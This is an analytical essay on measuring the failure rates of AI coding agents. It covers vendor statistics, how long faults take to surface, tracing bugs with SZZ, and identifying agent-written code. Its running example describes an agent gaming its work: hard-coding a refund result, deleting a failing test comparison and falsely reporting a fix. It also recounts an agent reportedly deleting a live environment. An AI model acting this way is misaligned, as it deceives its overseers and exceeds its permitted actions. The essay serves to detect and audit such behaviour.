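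The accompanying calculator estimates the cost of instability. In its sample case, a company's change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI, and the additional downtime costs $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). The rise is assumed, not measured, and companies can substitute their own numbers. The 2025 survey could not have detected this rise in a single team because 5% and 6% fall in the same band.

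People have already confused this assumption with measurements from elsewhere. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) credits DORA's report with finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%, and lists the assumed rise from 5% to 6% beside them. The two incident figures match those of Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering data.

There is no newer annual survey to settle the matter. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced in early September 2026 that it would not run one this year or publish a 2026 edition of its main report. Circei runs Waydev, another seller of engineering analytics, and warns readers to discount what such vendors claim now that the neutral benchmark is gone. DORA was not entirely neutral either, since it belongs to Google Cloud, which sells AI tools to developers, but it published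 its questions and did not sell a product for computing the answers.

### From 242.7% to 14.5%

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses about two years of records from customers' development tools, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-use quarters.

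A few months later, Faros AI's *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reported an increase of only 14.5%, based on the most recent 12 months of data. Most of the other figures had worsened.

| Measure | Change in the spring report | Change in the later dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
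| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |

The different periods being compared may explain much of the swing. Each percentage is a change from a starting level, and the starting levels probably differ. The spring comparison could reach back to early 2024, when many teams barely used AI. The later data began around mid-2025, when incident rates may already have been high. Suppose a team had one incident per 100 pull requests in 2024 and 3.4 by mid-2025. A further rise of 14.5% would bring it to 3.9. Faros AI suggests that individual changes may now be safer than they were during the transition, but a smaller increase doesn't show that the incident rate fell.

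In the spring comparison, the quarters with high AI use also mostly came later than those with low use. Any other change over those two years, such as a new system for logging incidents, would look like an effect of AI.

A change in what counts as an incident is another possible cause. A customer that starts to log minor faults as incidents will report a higher count. Faros AI writes in its spring report that the probability of an incident for each merged pull request has more than tripled. A repost of the text, titled *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, corrects "probability" to "ratio", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents don't come from the most recent merge.

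The sample may also have changed. The later article gives the same totals of developers and teams, but Faros AI doesn't state whether they are the same people. In the spring report, Faros AI included a measure only if at least six companies supplied data and its correlation with AI use was statistically significant. The incident figures could therefore rest on far fewer companies than the headline total suggests, and selecting only statistically significant correlations tends to exaggerate their strength. Faros AI did not measure incidents per pull request in 2025, according to its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

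The spring figures are also hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, but the published increase is 242.7%. With that rise in incidents, the published increase would require total merged pull requests to have fallen by more than half.

One possible reason is that Faros AI calculated a percentage for each team and then combined them, though its methods section doesn't explain how. A simple average could give small teams a lot of influence:

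| Team | Pull requests per period | Incidents before | Incidents after | Change in incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 10 | +900% |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Average of the two teams' changes | | | | +450% |
| Both teams pooled | 1,100 | 51 | 60 | +18% |

The two bottom rows describe the same incidents. If Faros AI averaged its results in this way, a few teams with almost no incidents at the start could account for most of the 242.7%. The later figures are easier to reconcile, because they would be consistent if merged pull requests had almost doubled.

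Larger pull requests could also raise the ratio. If every line of code carries the same risk, pull requests that are 51.3% larger should cause 51.3% more incidents each, which would explain only a small part of the spring increase. In the later dataset, pull request size grew by 71.8% but incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%, so incidents per changed line may have fallen by about a third. Faros AI says it plans to examine the effect of size in a future edition.

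Batches may also have grown. Weekly deployments fell by 11.7% in the roughly one tenth of the spring data that includes them. If those teams also merged 16.2% more pull requests, each deployment carried about 32% more of them. If each change has a 3% chance of causing a failure, going from ten changes per deployment to thirteen raises the change failure rate from 26% to 33%, with no change in quality.

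### How much of this concerns agents?

Less than 1% of the pull requests in the spring report came from agents that worked without a person starting the task. But Faros AI attributes much of the growth in accepted AI code to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, which can edit files directly while the pull request carries the developer's name. The data therefore include a lot of unlabeled agent work, and the incident figures describe teams that use AI rather than changes that an agent wrote.

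A less dramatic figure, the 12.6% rise in the share of reopened tickets, may come closest to measuring false completion. Faros AI considers it a strong signal because each ticket had already met somebody's definition of done, but tickets also reopen for reasons unrelated to a failed fix.

DORA holds that strong engineering practices protect a company from AI's effect on stability, but Faros AI found the same deterioration in its customers with strong practices. Faros AI argues that surveys record how developers feel, and that feelings lag behind events. Its preferred remedy is to give agents better context and guardrails so that they write better code. Faros AI sells products for managing AI-driven development, so it gains from alarming numbers, although this doesn't make them wrong.

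The later article also reports a survey of 200 technology leaders by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live services. Of those leaders, 94% rated AI-generated code above human code at the time of review, but 78% of their organisations had seen production incidents rise. Gamed work could contribute to this difference because it is made to look finished at review. The growth in code volume could also contribute, since it would produce more incidents even if the code were better.

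### Failures before production

CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, has more recent data on an earlier stage. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter Confident Commit, summarises more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Success rates on the main branch (the shared version of the code) had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on side branches but only 17% on the main branch, so much of the extra work had not yet been merged into the shared code.

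These runs happen before deployment, so they don't measure incidents. A higher success rate can mean that agents write better code or that developers check it more carefully. CircleCI found that teams were running more validation per run, which favours the second explanation. But an agent that deletes a failing comparison also turns a failed build into a successful one. The refund fix with the weakened test would raise CircleCI's success rate and go live without triggering an alarm. It would also slightly lower the change failure rate, because it adds an apparently successful deployment to the total.

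## How long does each signal take to arrive?

The crashing checkout page set off an alarm within minutes of going live, but the accountant found the wrong refunds only after two months. A company that reviews its records after four weeks would count the first gamed change as a failure and the second as a success.

Several of the agent studies recorded when failures appeared as well as how many there were. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, measured how soon developers removed functions and classes that a pull request had introduced. The best evidence on faults that stay hidden much longer comes from large projects with long histories. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured how long bugs lasted in the Linux kernel. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the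 Code?*, did the same for security vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects.

| Signal | Delay | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failed deployment | — (probably minutes to days) | The definition requires immediate intervention |
| Revert | — | Kraishan counted reverts within 90 days but did not report when they came |
| Follow-up fix | Half of the fixes in the first 30 days came within a week | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
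| Reopened bug | — | Depends on when somebody tests or uses the fix |
| Corrective churn | By day 180, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's | Xia and Miller |
| Removed function or class | Median of 3 days for agents' code, 34 for people's | Pham and Ghaleb |
| Bug in the Linux kernel | Median of 0.7 years, mean of 2.1 | Qu |
| Security vulnerability | Median of 3.0 years, mean of 4.1 | Alexopoulos and colleagues |

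A dash means the row has no measured delay, only an expectation based on how the measure works. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the delays for follow-up fixes and corrective churn are counted from the merge, while those in the last two rows are counted from the commit that introduced the fault to the one that fixed it.

### The first weeks

Follow-up fixes come early, whether an agent or a human wrote the original change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes already had more fixes than humans' on the first day. But they stopped looking after 30 days, so half of all eventual fixes may take much longer than a week.

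Xia and Miller followed lines of code for up to 13 months and saw a similar pattern. Bug fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks for both agent and human code. The agents' curve rose above the human one early, and the two then ran roughly parallel. They also found no clear difference in the agents' relative rate of corrections before and after day 21. A company could therefore learn within a month or so whether its agents' code needs more repairs than people's, but not how many it will eventually need.

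The medians from Pham and Ghaleb suggest a much larger gap between agents and people, but they cover only the functions and classes that developers removed. Developers removed 7.33% of the 7,338 functions and classes in agents' pull requests (about 540) and 4.10% of the 8,089 in people's (about 330).

There was also less time for slow removals to appear in the agents' code. About two thirds of the agents' pull requests in the study came from Codex, which OpenAI released in mid-May 2025, and the pull requests end in July. If the search for removals also ended then, it would miss any Codex function that a developer deleted after four months, which would shorten the agents' median more than the human one.

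Pham and Ghaleb think the kind of work explains much of the difference, because agents did more documentation and testing, which change quickly. In their example, a function arrived in a documentation-related pull request and was gone two days later. The program that found the functions used simple text patterns in three programming languages, so it may have missed some functions or counted some that appeared only in comments. For a related measure, the time until someone next modified a new file, the paper gives a human median of 23 days in the text but 29.2 in a table. Developers quickly deleting stubs could explain the difference, but so could agents writing more temporary code.

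### Faults that stay hidden

*Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that developers fix many faults on the same day or within the same week, while most of the others last for months or years. This pattern appears in two collections of real bugs and in earlier research.

*An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) covers 20 projects of the Apache Software Foundation. It calls a bug dormant if it enters the software in one version but nobody reports it until after the next version is out. In the median version, 33% of the bugs were dormant, and 18.9% of the bugs reported against a version came from an earlier one. A company that judges each release by the bugs reported against it would therefore blame some releases for bugs introduced in earlier ones.

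More experienced developers tended to fix the dormant bugs, and the researchers read 714 bug reports for root causes that might explain this. Dormant bugs mostly involved corner cases and wrong control flow, where the program takes the wrong path through its steps. These are harder to debug than the other bugs, which mostly involved functions that did the wrong thing. The swallowed payment error in the refund example would fit the dormant group, since it matters only when the payment provider rejects a refund. Developers fixed dormant bugs a median of 5 days after they were reported, compared with 8 for other bugs, so most of the delay came before the report.

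Some bugs in the Linux kernel take years to find. Qu measured how long bugs lasted from the tags that kernel developers add to a fix to name the commit that introduced the bug. The figures cover only the roughly 28% of fixes that have a tag. Of about 125,000 bugs, 57% were found within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, lasted 5.1 years on average. One memory bug entered the kernel in August 2006, in a commit that fixed another bug, and stayed until August 2025. To trigger it, a developer had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

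Security vulnerabilities last even longer, perhaps because they often cause no trouble until someone attacks. Alexopoulos and colleagues found large differences between projects, from a mean of about 2 years in the browser Chromium to almost 9 in the network tool Tcpdump. Overall, the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,501 days:

P(fixed within *t* days) = 1 − e^(−t/1501)

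By this formula, developers fix about 2% of vulnerabilities within 30 days, 6% within 90 days and 22% within a year. The shares for short periods are rough, because the researchers had to estimate when most of the vulnerabilities entered the code. The shares also leave out undiscovered vulnerabilities.

Early reports therefore come mostly from faults that are easy to notice. Suppose 20 gamed changes are defective. Ten cause crashes, and people find half of the remaining ones every three days. The other ten are as hard to notice as a typical vulnerability. After 90 days, the company has almost certainly found all ten that cause crashes and at most one or two of the others. About half of the defective changes are still in use, but new reports have nearly stopped, so it looks as if little is left to find.

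Companies can detect bugs sooner by searching for them, for example with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs and checks for crashes. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined projects that run fuzzers continuously and found a median of 4.8 days between a bug's introduction and its detection, excluding bugs that appeared only intermittently or blocked the fuzzer itself. It cites earlier work in which vulnerabilities had a median lifespan of 438 days, though that figure includes repair time.

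Even constant fuzzing can't find every bug. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) examined 20 recent bugs found by Syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel. Syzbot couldn't reach three of them until developers updated its descriptions of the kernel's functions, and two were hidden behind other bugs. An ordinary fuzzer would also miss a refund of 25 euros instead of 18, because nothing crashes. The shop would have to add a rule for the fuzzer to check, such as "a refund never exceeds the price paid".

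### Fast growth makes failure rates look low

Changes that have not failed when someone checks are right-censored, like the lines that were still unchanged when the churn studies ended. This censoring matters most for a team that is merging more and more code, because much of its code is too new to have failed.

Suppose a team merges 100 changes at the start of January and doubles the number every month. In each of the first three months after a merge, 2% of the changes turn out to be faulty, and none fail later, so the true failure rate is always 6%. At the end of June, the records look like this:

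| Merged at the start of | Changes | Failures so far | Failed within 30 days | Failed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 6 | 2% | 6% |
| February | 200 | 12 | 2% | 6% |
| March | 400 | 24 | 2% | 6% |
| April | 800 | 48 | 2% | 6% |
| May | 1,600 | 64 | 2% | Not yet known |
| June | 3,200 | 64 | 2% | Not yet known |
| All | 6,300 | 218 (3.5%) | 2% | 6% |

The team's failure rate to date is 3.5%, and it will stay close to that while the doubling continues, because about half of the code is always less than a month old. A second team that merged a steady 1,050 changes a month, with equally good code, would have a rate of 5.0%. If the growing team uses agents and the steady one doesn't, the agents' changes seem to fail about 30% less often. If the growing team then levels off at 3,200 changes a month, its rate rises to 4.5% by the end of August, although the code is no worse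 than before.

Dividing each month's failures by that month's merges increases the distortion. In June, the growing team has 112 failures and 3,200 merges (3.5%), while the steady team has 63 failures and 1,050 merges (6%).

The remedy is to compare changes at the same age. A 30-day cohort includes only changes merged at least 30 days ago and counts only failures in their first 30 days. With 30-day cohorts, both teams score 2%. With 90-day cohorts, both score 6%, but the growing team has to leave out its May and June changes, which are 76% of the total. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues likewise excluded 67 of the 130 merged pull requests by Claude Code because they used a 30-day window.

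The study also used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which keeps the newest changes. For each day after the merge, this method takes the changes still under observation and not yet repaired, and calculates the share repaired that day. It then combines the daily shares into an estimate for the whole period. By this method, an estimated 4.5% of agents' changes and 2.6% of people's had a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 3.68% and 2.34% when only fully observed changes counted. The difference suggests that the newest changes, especially the agents', needed somewhat more repairs.

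A cohort should start from all changes merged in a given month, not from known bugs, because the number of merged changes doesn't grow after the month ends. Qu reports that 69% of the kernel bugs introduced in 2022 were found within a year, up from 0% for 2010. But the 69% will fall if someone finds another 2022 bug in 2030. The 0% is also suspicious, because developers may rarely have tagged their fixes back then, in which case the quick repairs are missing from the data.

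Researchers who train programs to predict defects also have to choose how long to wait before labeling a change as clean. *IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which a change is labeled defective once someone traces a defect to it, and clean if a set waiting time passes first, though a later defect can still reverse the clean label. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a study in which Cabral, Minku and colleagues found discovery delays from one day to over 11 years, with medians typically near or below 90 days. They recommended waiting 90 days as a compromise. Where the median is close to 90 days, a 90-day window misses about half of the defects that people eventually discover.

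Waiting longer also has a drawback. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021), which used more than 4,000 defects from 19 Apache projects, found that ignoring the most recent releases reduced the errors from undiscovered defects, but that going back too far made predictions worse.

The length of the observation window can also change the result of a comparison. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman et al.) found that later commits modified agents' and people's lines at about the same rate in the first two weeks (a hazard ratio of 1.01). After that, they modified agents' lines less often, with a ratio of 0.85 between two weeks and 90 days and 0.65 from then on. A study that stopped at two weeks would have missed this difference. These ratios count every modification, not just repairs.

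### Results for last season's model

A 90-day cohort may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Suppose the company switches to a new model every three months. The 90-day results for changes made in a model's first week arrive just as the model is replaced, and those for its last week arrive three months later, when its successor is also about to be replaced. With 30-day cohorts, the company would have about two months to act on the first results before the next switch.

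Published research takes even longer. The agents' pull requests in AIDev end in July 2025, and Kraishan published results based on them more than a year later, in September 2026. New models also replace old ones while researchers are working. Transluce's judge, for example, was a newer model than the one that produced most of the sessions it checked for overselling.

Averages over a long period can hide changes in an agent's record. Across all their data, Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference between how soon Devin's lines and people's lines were changed (a hazard ratio of 0.95). Among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025 onwards, the ratio was 0.61, meaning Devin's code lasted longer. That comparison included only 133 of Devin's pull requests, and the shift could come from different tasks as well as a better agent. Still, a company that relied on the overall figure might have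 judged the current Devin by its older work.

### Can evidence at the merge replace the wait?

The delays would matter less if a company could spot bad changes when it merges them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested four signals available by then: review duration, the number of commits in the pull request, how much the code changed after the first version, and the number of review comments. Across all projects, agents' changes that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as those that didn't, with slightly shorter reviews and fewer comments.

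Within a project, the number of commits was more informative. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix, after adjusting for the number of files. Pull requests with more review comments also tended to need more fixes, the opposite of the pattern across projects. This may be because difficult changes attract more comments than easy ones in the same project, while projects that review everything closely have fewer faults overall.

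But few pull requests have ten times as many commits as their neighbours. In the researchers' model, going from one commit to three multiplies the odds of needing a fix by about 1.7. If 4.5% of changes normally need a fix, that raises the share to about 7.5%, so more than nine in ten of the flagged changes would be false alarms. The signal could also miss gaming altogether, because hard-coding the answer to the refund calculation takes one commit, while an agent that struggles with it honestly may need eight.

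Rahman and colleagues tried to predict whether and when someone would later modify a file that an agent had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a model that read the code scored 0.70 at predicting whether a file would be modified. A simpler model that used only the file's size and number of recent changes scored 0.78. To predict timing, they sorted the modified files into four groups, from "within a day" to "after more than a month". The best models scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for random guesses. Ranking individual lines by risk worked no better than ranking them by length.

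The simpler model mostly identifies files that change often. If the shop's developers edit the refund file every week, they will probably edit it again, whether or not the agent faked its fix.

Qu reports much better results for VulnBERT, a model that predicts whether a commit introduces a bug. On kernel commits from 2024, it flagged 92.2% of those that introduced a bug and only 1.2% of the safe ones. Qu's figures imply that about half of the test commits introduced bugs, a far higher share than at most companies. If 20 of 1,000 changes were bad, the same rates would produce about 18 correct warnings and 12 false ones, so the warnings would still be useful.

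However, VulnBERT looks for patterns typical of kernel bugs, such as memory that a program reserves and never releases. Qu warns that it can't catch logic errors that don't show in the form of the code, and that it learned only from bugs that people had found. A line that returns 18 euros is ordinary code, so to catch it at the merge, the shop would have to run the refund calculation on orders that the agent had never seen.

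## Can a later failure be traced to an agent's change, and to gaming?

Suppose nobody spots the fake refund fix at the merge, and customers later report wrong refunds. Before the shop can count this as gaming, it has to find the change that caused the failure, establish that its coding agent wrote it, and work out whether the agent faked the result or made an honest mistake. For twenty years, researchers have studied how to find faulty changes. Recognising agents' work is a newer problem, and no published study appears to connect later failures to evidence of gaming.

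### Working backwards from a fix

The standard way to find a faulty change is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) described in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* It starts from a fix and works backwards. Suppose the agent's pull request 412 closes the refund report on 3 March, a customer files a new report on 10 April, and a developer fixes the bug on 2 May. SZZ then takes four steps:

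1. It searches commit messages for bug numbers and finds the developer's fix.
2. It lists the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. It runs Git's blame command on the version just before the fix, to see which commit last touched each of those lines.
4. It discards commits made after the customer's report, since they can't have caused what the customer saw. (It makes some exceptions, for example for a late commit that was itself a failed attempt at a fix.)

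| Line that the fix changed | Last touched by | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20: returns 18 euros for the sample order | The agent, in pull request 412 | 3 March | Candidate |
| 24: calculates refunds from the list price | The developer who wrote the refund page | The year before | Candidate |
| 51: writes each refund to a log | A colleague | 20 April | Discarded |

Two candidates remain, and both deserve some blame, since the developer wrote the bug and the agent falsely reported that it was fixed. One variant of SZZ picks the most recent candidate, which is the agent's change. Another picks the candidate that changed the most lines, which is probably the developer's. If the repair had rewritten line 24 and left line 20 alone, SZZ would have identified only the developer's change. SZZ can therefore miss a fake fix because the bug itself came from an earlier change.

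SZZ can also miss gaming in other cases. If an agent leaves out a requirement, the repair may only add lines, so there are no earlier lines to run blame on. If an agent deletes a comparison from a test, its change adds no lines that blame could trace back to it. And if a formatting program has since re-indented line 20, blame points to the formatter's change, though some later versions of SZZ ignore such cosmetic changes.

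*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often SZZ fails to identify the commit that caused a bug. Linux kernel developers often name the faulty commit when they fix a bug, which gave the study 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes. It tested six versions of SZZ. Precision, the share of named commits that were right, and recall, the share of real causes that the algorithm found, were both between 0.40 and 0.60. About 17% of the fixes removed no lines. Only 0.7% of the causes added no lines, but a gamed test deletion would fall into this group.

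*AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that no method based on blame can find nearly a quarter of the causes, because the fix removes no lines or the cause is in a different file. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which changing only the method of comparing two versions of a file changed SZZ's result for 6% to 13% of fixes.

These tests start from a known fix, but many projects don't label their fixes so carefully. Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla to a code change.

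Errors in tracing tend to make agents and people look more alike. Suppose agents write 300 of 1,000 changes, and 6% of their changes cause a bug, compared with 3% of people's. If SZZ traces half of the bugs to the right change and the rest to a random change, the measured rates are about 5.0% and 3.5%. Agents then seem 1.4 times as likely to cause a bug, when they are actually twice as likely. Real errors may not be random, since SZZ may trace more bugs to large changes simply because they touch more lines.

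AI agents are now better than SZZ at finding the commit that introduced a bug. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) gave an agent the fix and the history of every file the fix changed. The agent turned the fix into short search terms, searched older commits for them and read the matches. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 on Linux data, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method and 0.54 for the original SZZ. But it searched only the files the fix changed, so it would miss a cause in any other file.

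A company can avoid much of this guesswork by asking developers to name the faulty change whenever they fix a bug, as the kernel developers do. For the refund bug, the company would also have to ask which earlier change had been submitted as a fix.

### One outage, two explanations

Incidents are harder to trace than bugs because they often have several causes, and people may disagree about which one to record. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services, AWS Cost Explorer, failed in a region in mainland China. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both sides of the dispute that followed. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

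In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited and said no customer had asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

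The two explanations are compatible. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete the environment and the access settings let it do so. Stricter settings or a more careful agent would probably have prevented the outage. In its reply, Amazon didn't discuss what Kiro did. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon has a reason to prefer the access explanation because it sells Kiro.

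The two sides also disagree about how many AWS outages AI tools caused, with the newspaper's account implying two and Amazon's implying none. The newspaper reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

If an incident log has space for only one root cause, a company has to choose between the agent's action and the access settings. Separate entries would record both. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access, a sensible precaution whichever cause mattered more.

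Nobody has suggested that Kiro faked anything. It also reportedly acted on a live system, so there may be no merged change for SZZ to find.

### Did an agent write the change?

Once the shop has found the faulty change, it can look for marks that an agent left. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) explains how agents are identified in the AIDev dataset, and Gupta used similar marks in Greptile's data.

| Mark | Example | When it fails |
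|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Copilot and Devin open pull requests under their own accounts | A developer runs an agent and submits the work personally |
| Committer name | Cursor's name appears as committer in 92.5% of its pull requests in AIDev | The agent uses the developer's name |
| Co-author line | Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author | The developer removes the line or turns it off |
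| Branch name | The Codex app starts branch names with "codex/" | The developer chooses another name |

A company that looked only for bot accounts would attribute nearly all of its agents' failures to people. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Gupta's data had a bot as their author, but nearly 20% of those from March 2026 had a footer naming an agent, and about 32,000 others that month had a Codex branch name. Using all the marks together, Gupta found evidence of full AI authorship in 24% of the pull requests merged in March and 27.6% of those merged in April, up from 0.86% in February 2025. Gupta treats these shares as minimums.

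Settings also affect the marks that identify an agent's work. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its co-author line with any text, and that Cursor lets them turn its line off. In three consecutive releases, Visual Studio Code changed its default setting for naming Copilot as co-author. An agent's recorded share of failures could therefore rise or fall after a software update, even if people kept using the agent in the same way.

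A correct label on a pull request doesn't show who wrote the faulty line. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests had undergone further changes, including bug fixes. If a developer introduces the fault while adjusting the refund calculation in an agent's pull request, the failure will probably count against the agent.

AI can also contribute to a failure without writing any code. In March 2026, Amazon described an incident in its online shop in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. None of the code involved was written by AI, so marking code by author would not reveal the tool's role.

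### Recognising agents by their style

If the marks are missing, a program can try to recognise an agent from the way it writes. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features such as the length of commit messages and the number of bullet points. The classifier achieved an F1 score of 97.2% at identifying which of the five agents wrote each pull request, but it was not tested on distinguishing agents from people. It also recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and misattributed many of the others to Devin.

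Horikawa and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify individual commits written by agents after removing the authorship marks. The commits came from 1,226 projects, and agents had written 5.9% of those in the main test. The most precise detector found half of the agents' commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged were by agents. In a set of 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 88, of which about 29 would be by agents.

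The detectors relied mostly on long messages and large changes. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same projects. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size, the detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.60, little better than guessing. A developer who shortens the agent's message may therefore hide its involvement completely. People's messages have also grown longer since AI assistants appeared, so the difference in length may shrink.

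Sometimes even a person with all the public evidence can't tell whether an agent wrote a change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the commits had no agent marks. A study that used such marks to identify agent work would have counted the pull request as human work.

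### Recording authorship from the start

Authorship records would be more reliable if the tools made them as they wrote the code. In January 2026 the company behind Cursor published a draft standard for this, *Agent Trace*, for comment. According to a guide by the software company Morph, the standard's fields include the lines that changed, the model, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and whether the contributor was human, AI, mixed or unknown. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks put Agent Trace in the "Assess" category of its technology guide, and noted that Git's blame command can't show whether a person or an AI changed a line.

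Git AI, a tool with the same purpose, has agents report exactly which lines they wrote. It stores these reports in notes attached to the project's history, with links to transcripts kept elsewhere. Its developers consider it a mistake to guess authorship from the code. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that combines a record of who produced each file with a replay of the session.

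These records depend on the tool supporting the standard. If a developer copies code from a chatbot that doesn't, the lines will probably be counted as human-written. A line count also can't show whether the agent did what it claimed, so the links to conversations are more useful for detecting gaming than the authorship labels are.

### Mislabelled work and uneven tasks

Unmarked agent work affects comparisons between agents and humans because it is usually counted as human. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb found that at least 5% of AIDev's 6,618 "human" pull requests disclosed help from an agent. The true share must be at least as high, since some developers disclose nothing.

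Suppose 6% of agents' changes fail and 3% of people's do, and unmarked agent work fails as often as marked work:

| Agent work in the "human" group | Measured human failure rate | Agents' rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.6% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 1.3 |

The distortion is small at 5%, but at 50% most of the difference disappears. Any unmarked agent code in Xia and Miller's data would make their estimate of agents' extra corrections too low. However, developers who remove the marks may also rewrite more of the agent's code, which would make the effect harder to predict.

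The tasks agents are given can bias a comparison with people in either direction. Suppose agents and people are equally good, and both fail on 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If 80% of the agents' tasks are easy, their failure rate is 1.8%. If only 40% of the people's tasks are easy, theirs is 3.4%. The agents look almost twice as reliable only because their work was easier. If a team instead gives its agents the bugs nobody else could fix, the agents will look less reliable than people.

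Comparing work within one project or by one developer removes some of this bias, but developers may still keep the risky tasks for themselves. The best remedy is to assign suitable tasks to agents or people at random. This would also reduce the labelling problem, because the team would know from the start which tasks went to agents.

### Two per cent disappears in the average

Even perfect authorship records would only show how often agents' changes fail compared with people's. Gamed changes may be such a small share of agents' changes that they barely affect the agents' average failure rate.

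Suppose people's changes have 2.7 reverts per 1,000 merges, close to the rate in Gupta's data. If the agents' rate is twice as high, how many merges does a company need to detect the difference? The usual approximation for comparing two rates is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of merges in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two revert rates. 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With revert rates of 0.0027 and 0.0054, n is about 8,700.

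Now suppose agents' honest changes are as good as people's, but agents game 2% of their changes and developers revert those ten times as often. The agents' overall rate is then:

0.98 × 2.7 + 0.02 × 27 ≈ 3.2 reverts per 1,000 merges

A tenfold difference in the gamed changes becomes an 18% difference in the average. The company needs about 195,000 merges per group to detect it.

| Assumption about agents' changes | Reverts per 1,000 | Merges needed per group |
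|---|---|---|
| All are reverted twice as often | 5.4 | 8,700 |
| 2% are gamed and reverted ten times as often | 3.2 | 195,000 |
| 1% are gamed and reverted ten times as often | 2.9 | 750,000 |
| 2% are gamed and reverted five times as often | 2.9 | 940,000 |

A company with 1,000 merges a month in each group would need more than 16 years to reach 195,000. By then it would have replaced its agents many times. The tenfold figure is also generous, because developers often repair a fake fix without reverting it.

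Follow-up fixes are a more common signal, so detecting a change in them takes less data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified follow-up fixes for 2.34% of people's changes. If agents game 2% of their changes and the gamed changes need fixes ten times as often, about 22,000 merges per group would be enough to detect the difference. That is still almost two years of work for the same company.

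Greptile's customers merge enough code in a month to detect an 18% difference in reverts. But a slightly harder mix of tasks could produce the same difference without any gaming. More data would make the company more confident in the result without removing that bias.

### Auditing 500 changes

The company can instead choose 500 of its agents' merged changes at random and have reviewers check each one for gaming. If they find 10 gamed changes, the estimated gaming rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. At half an hour per change, the review would take 250 hours, and the company wouldn't have to wait for failures.

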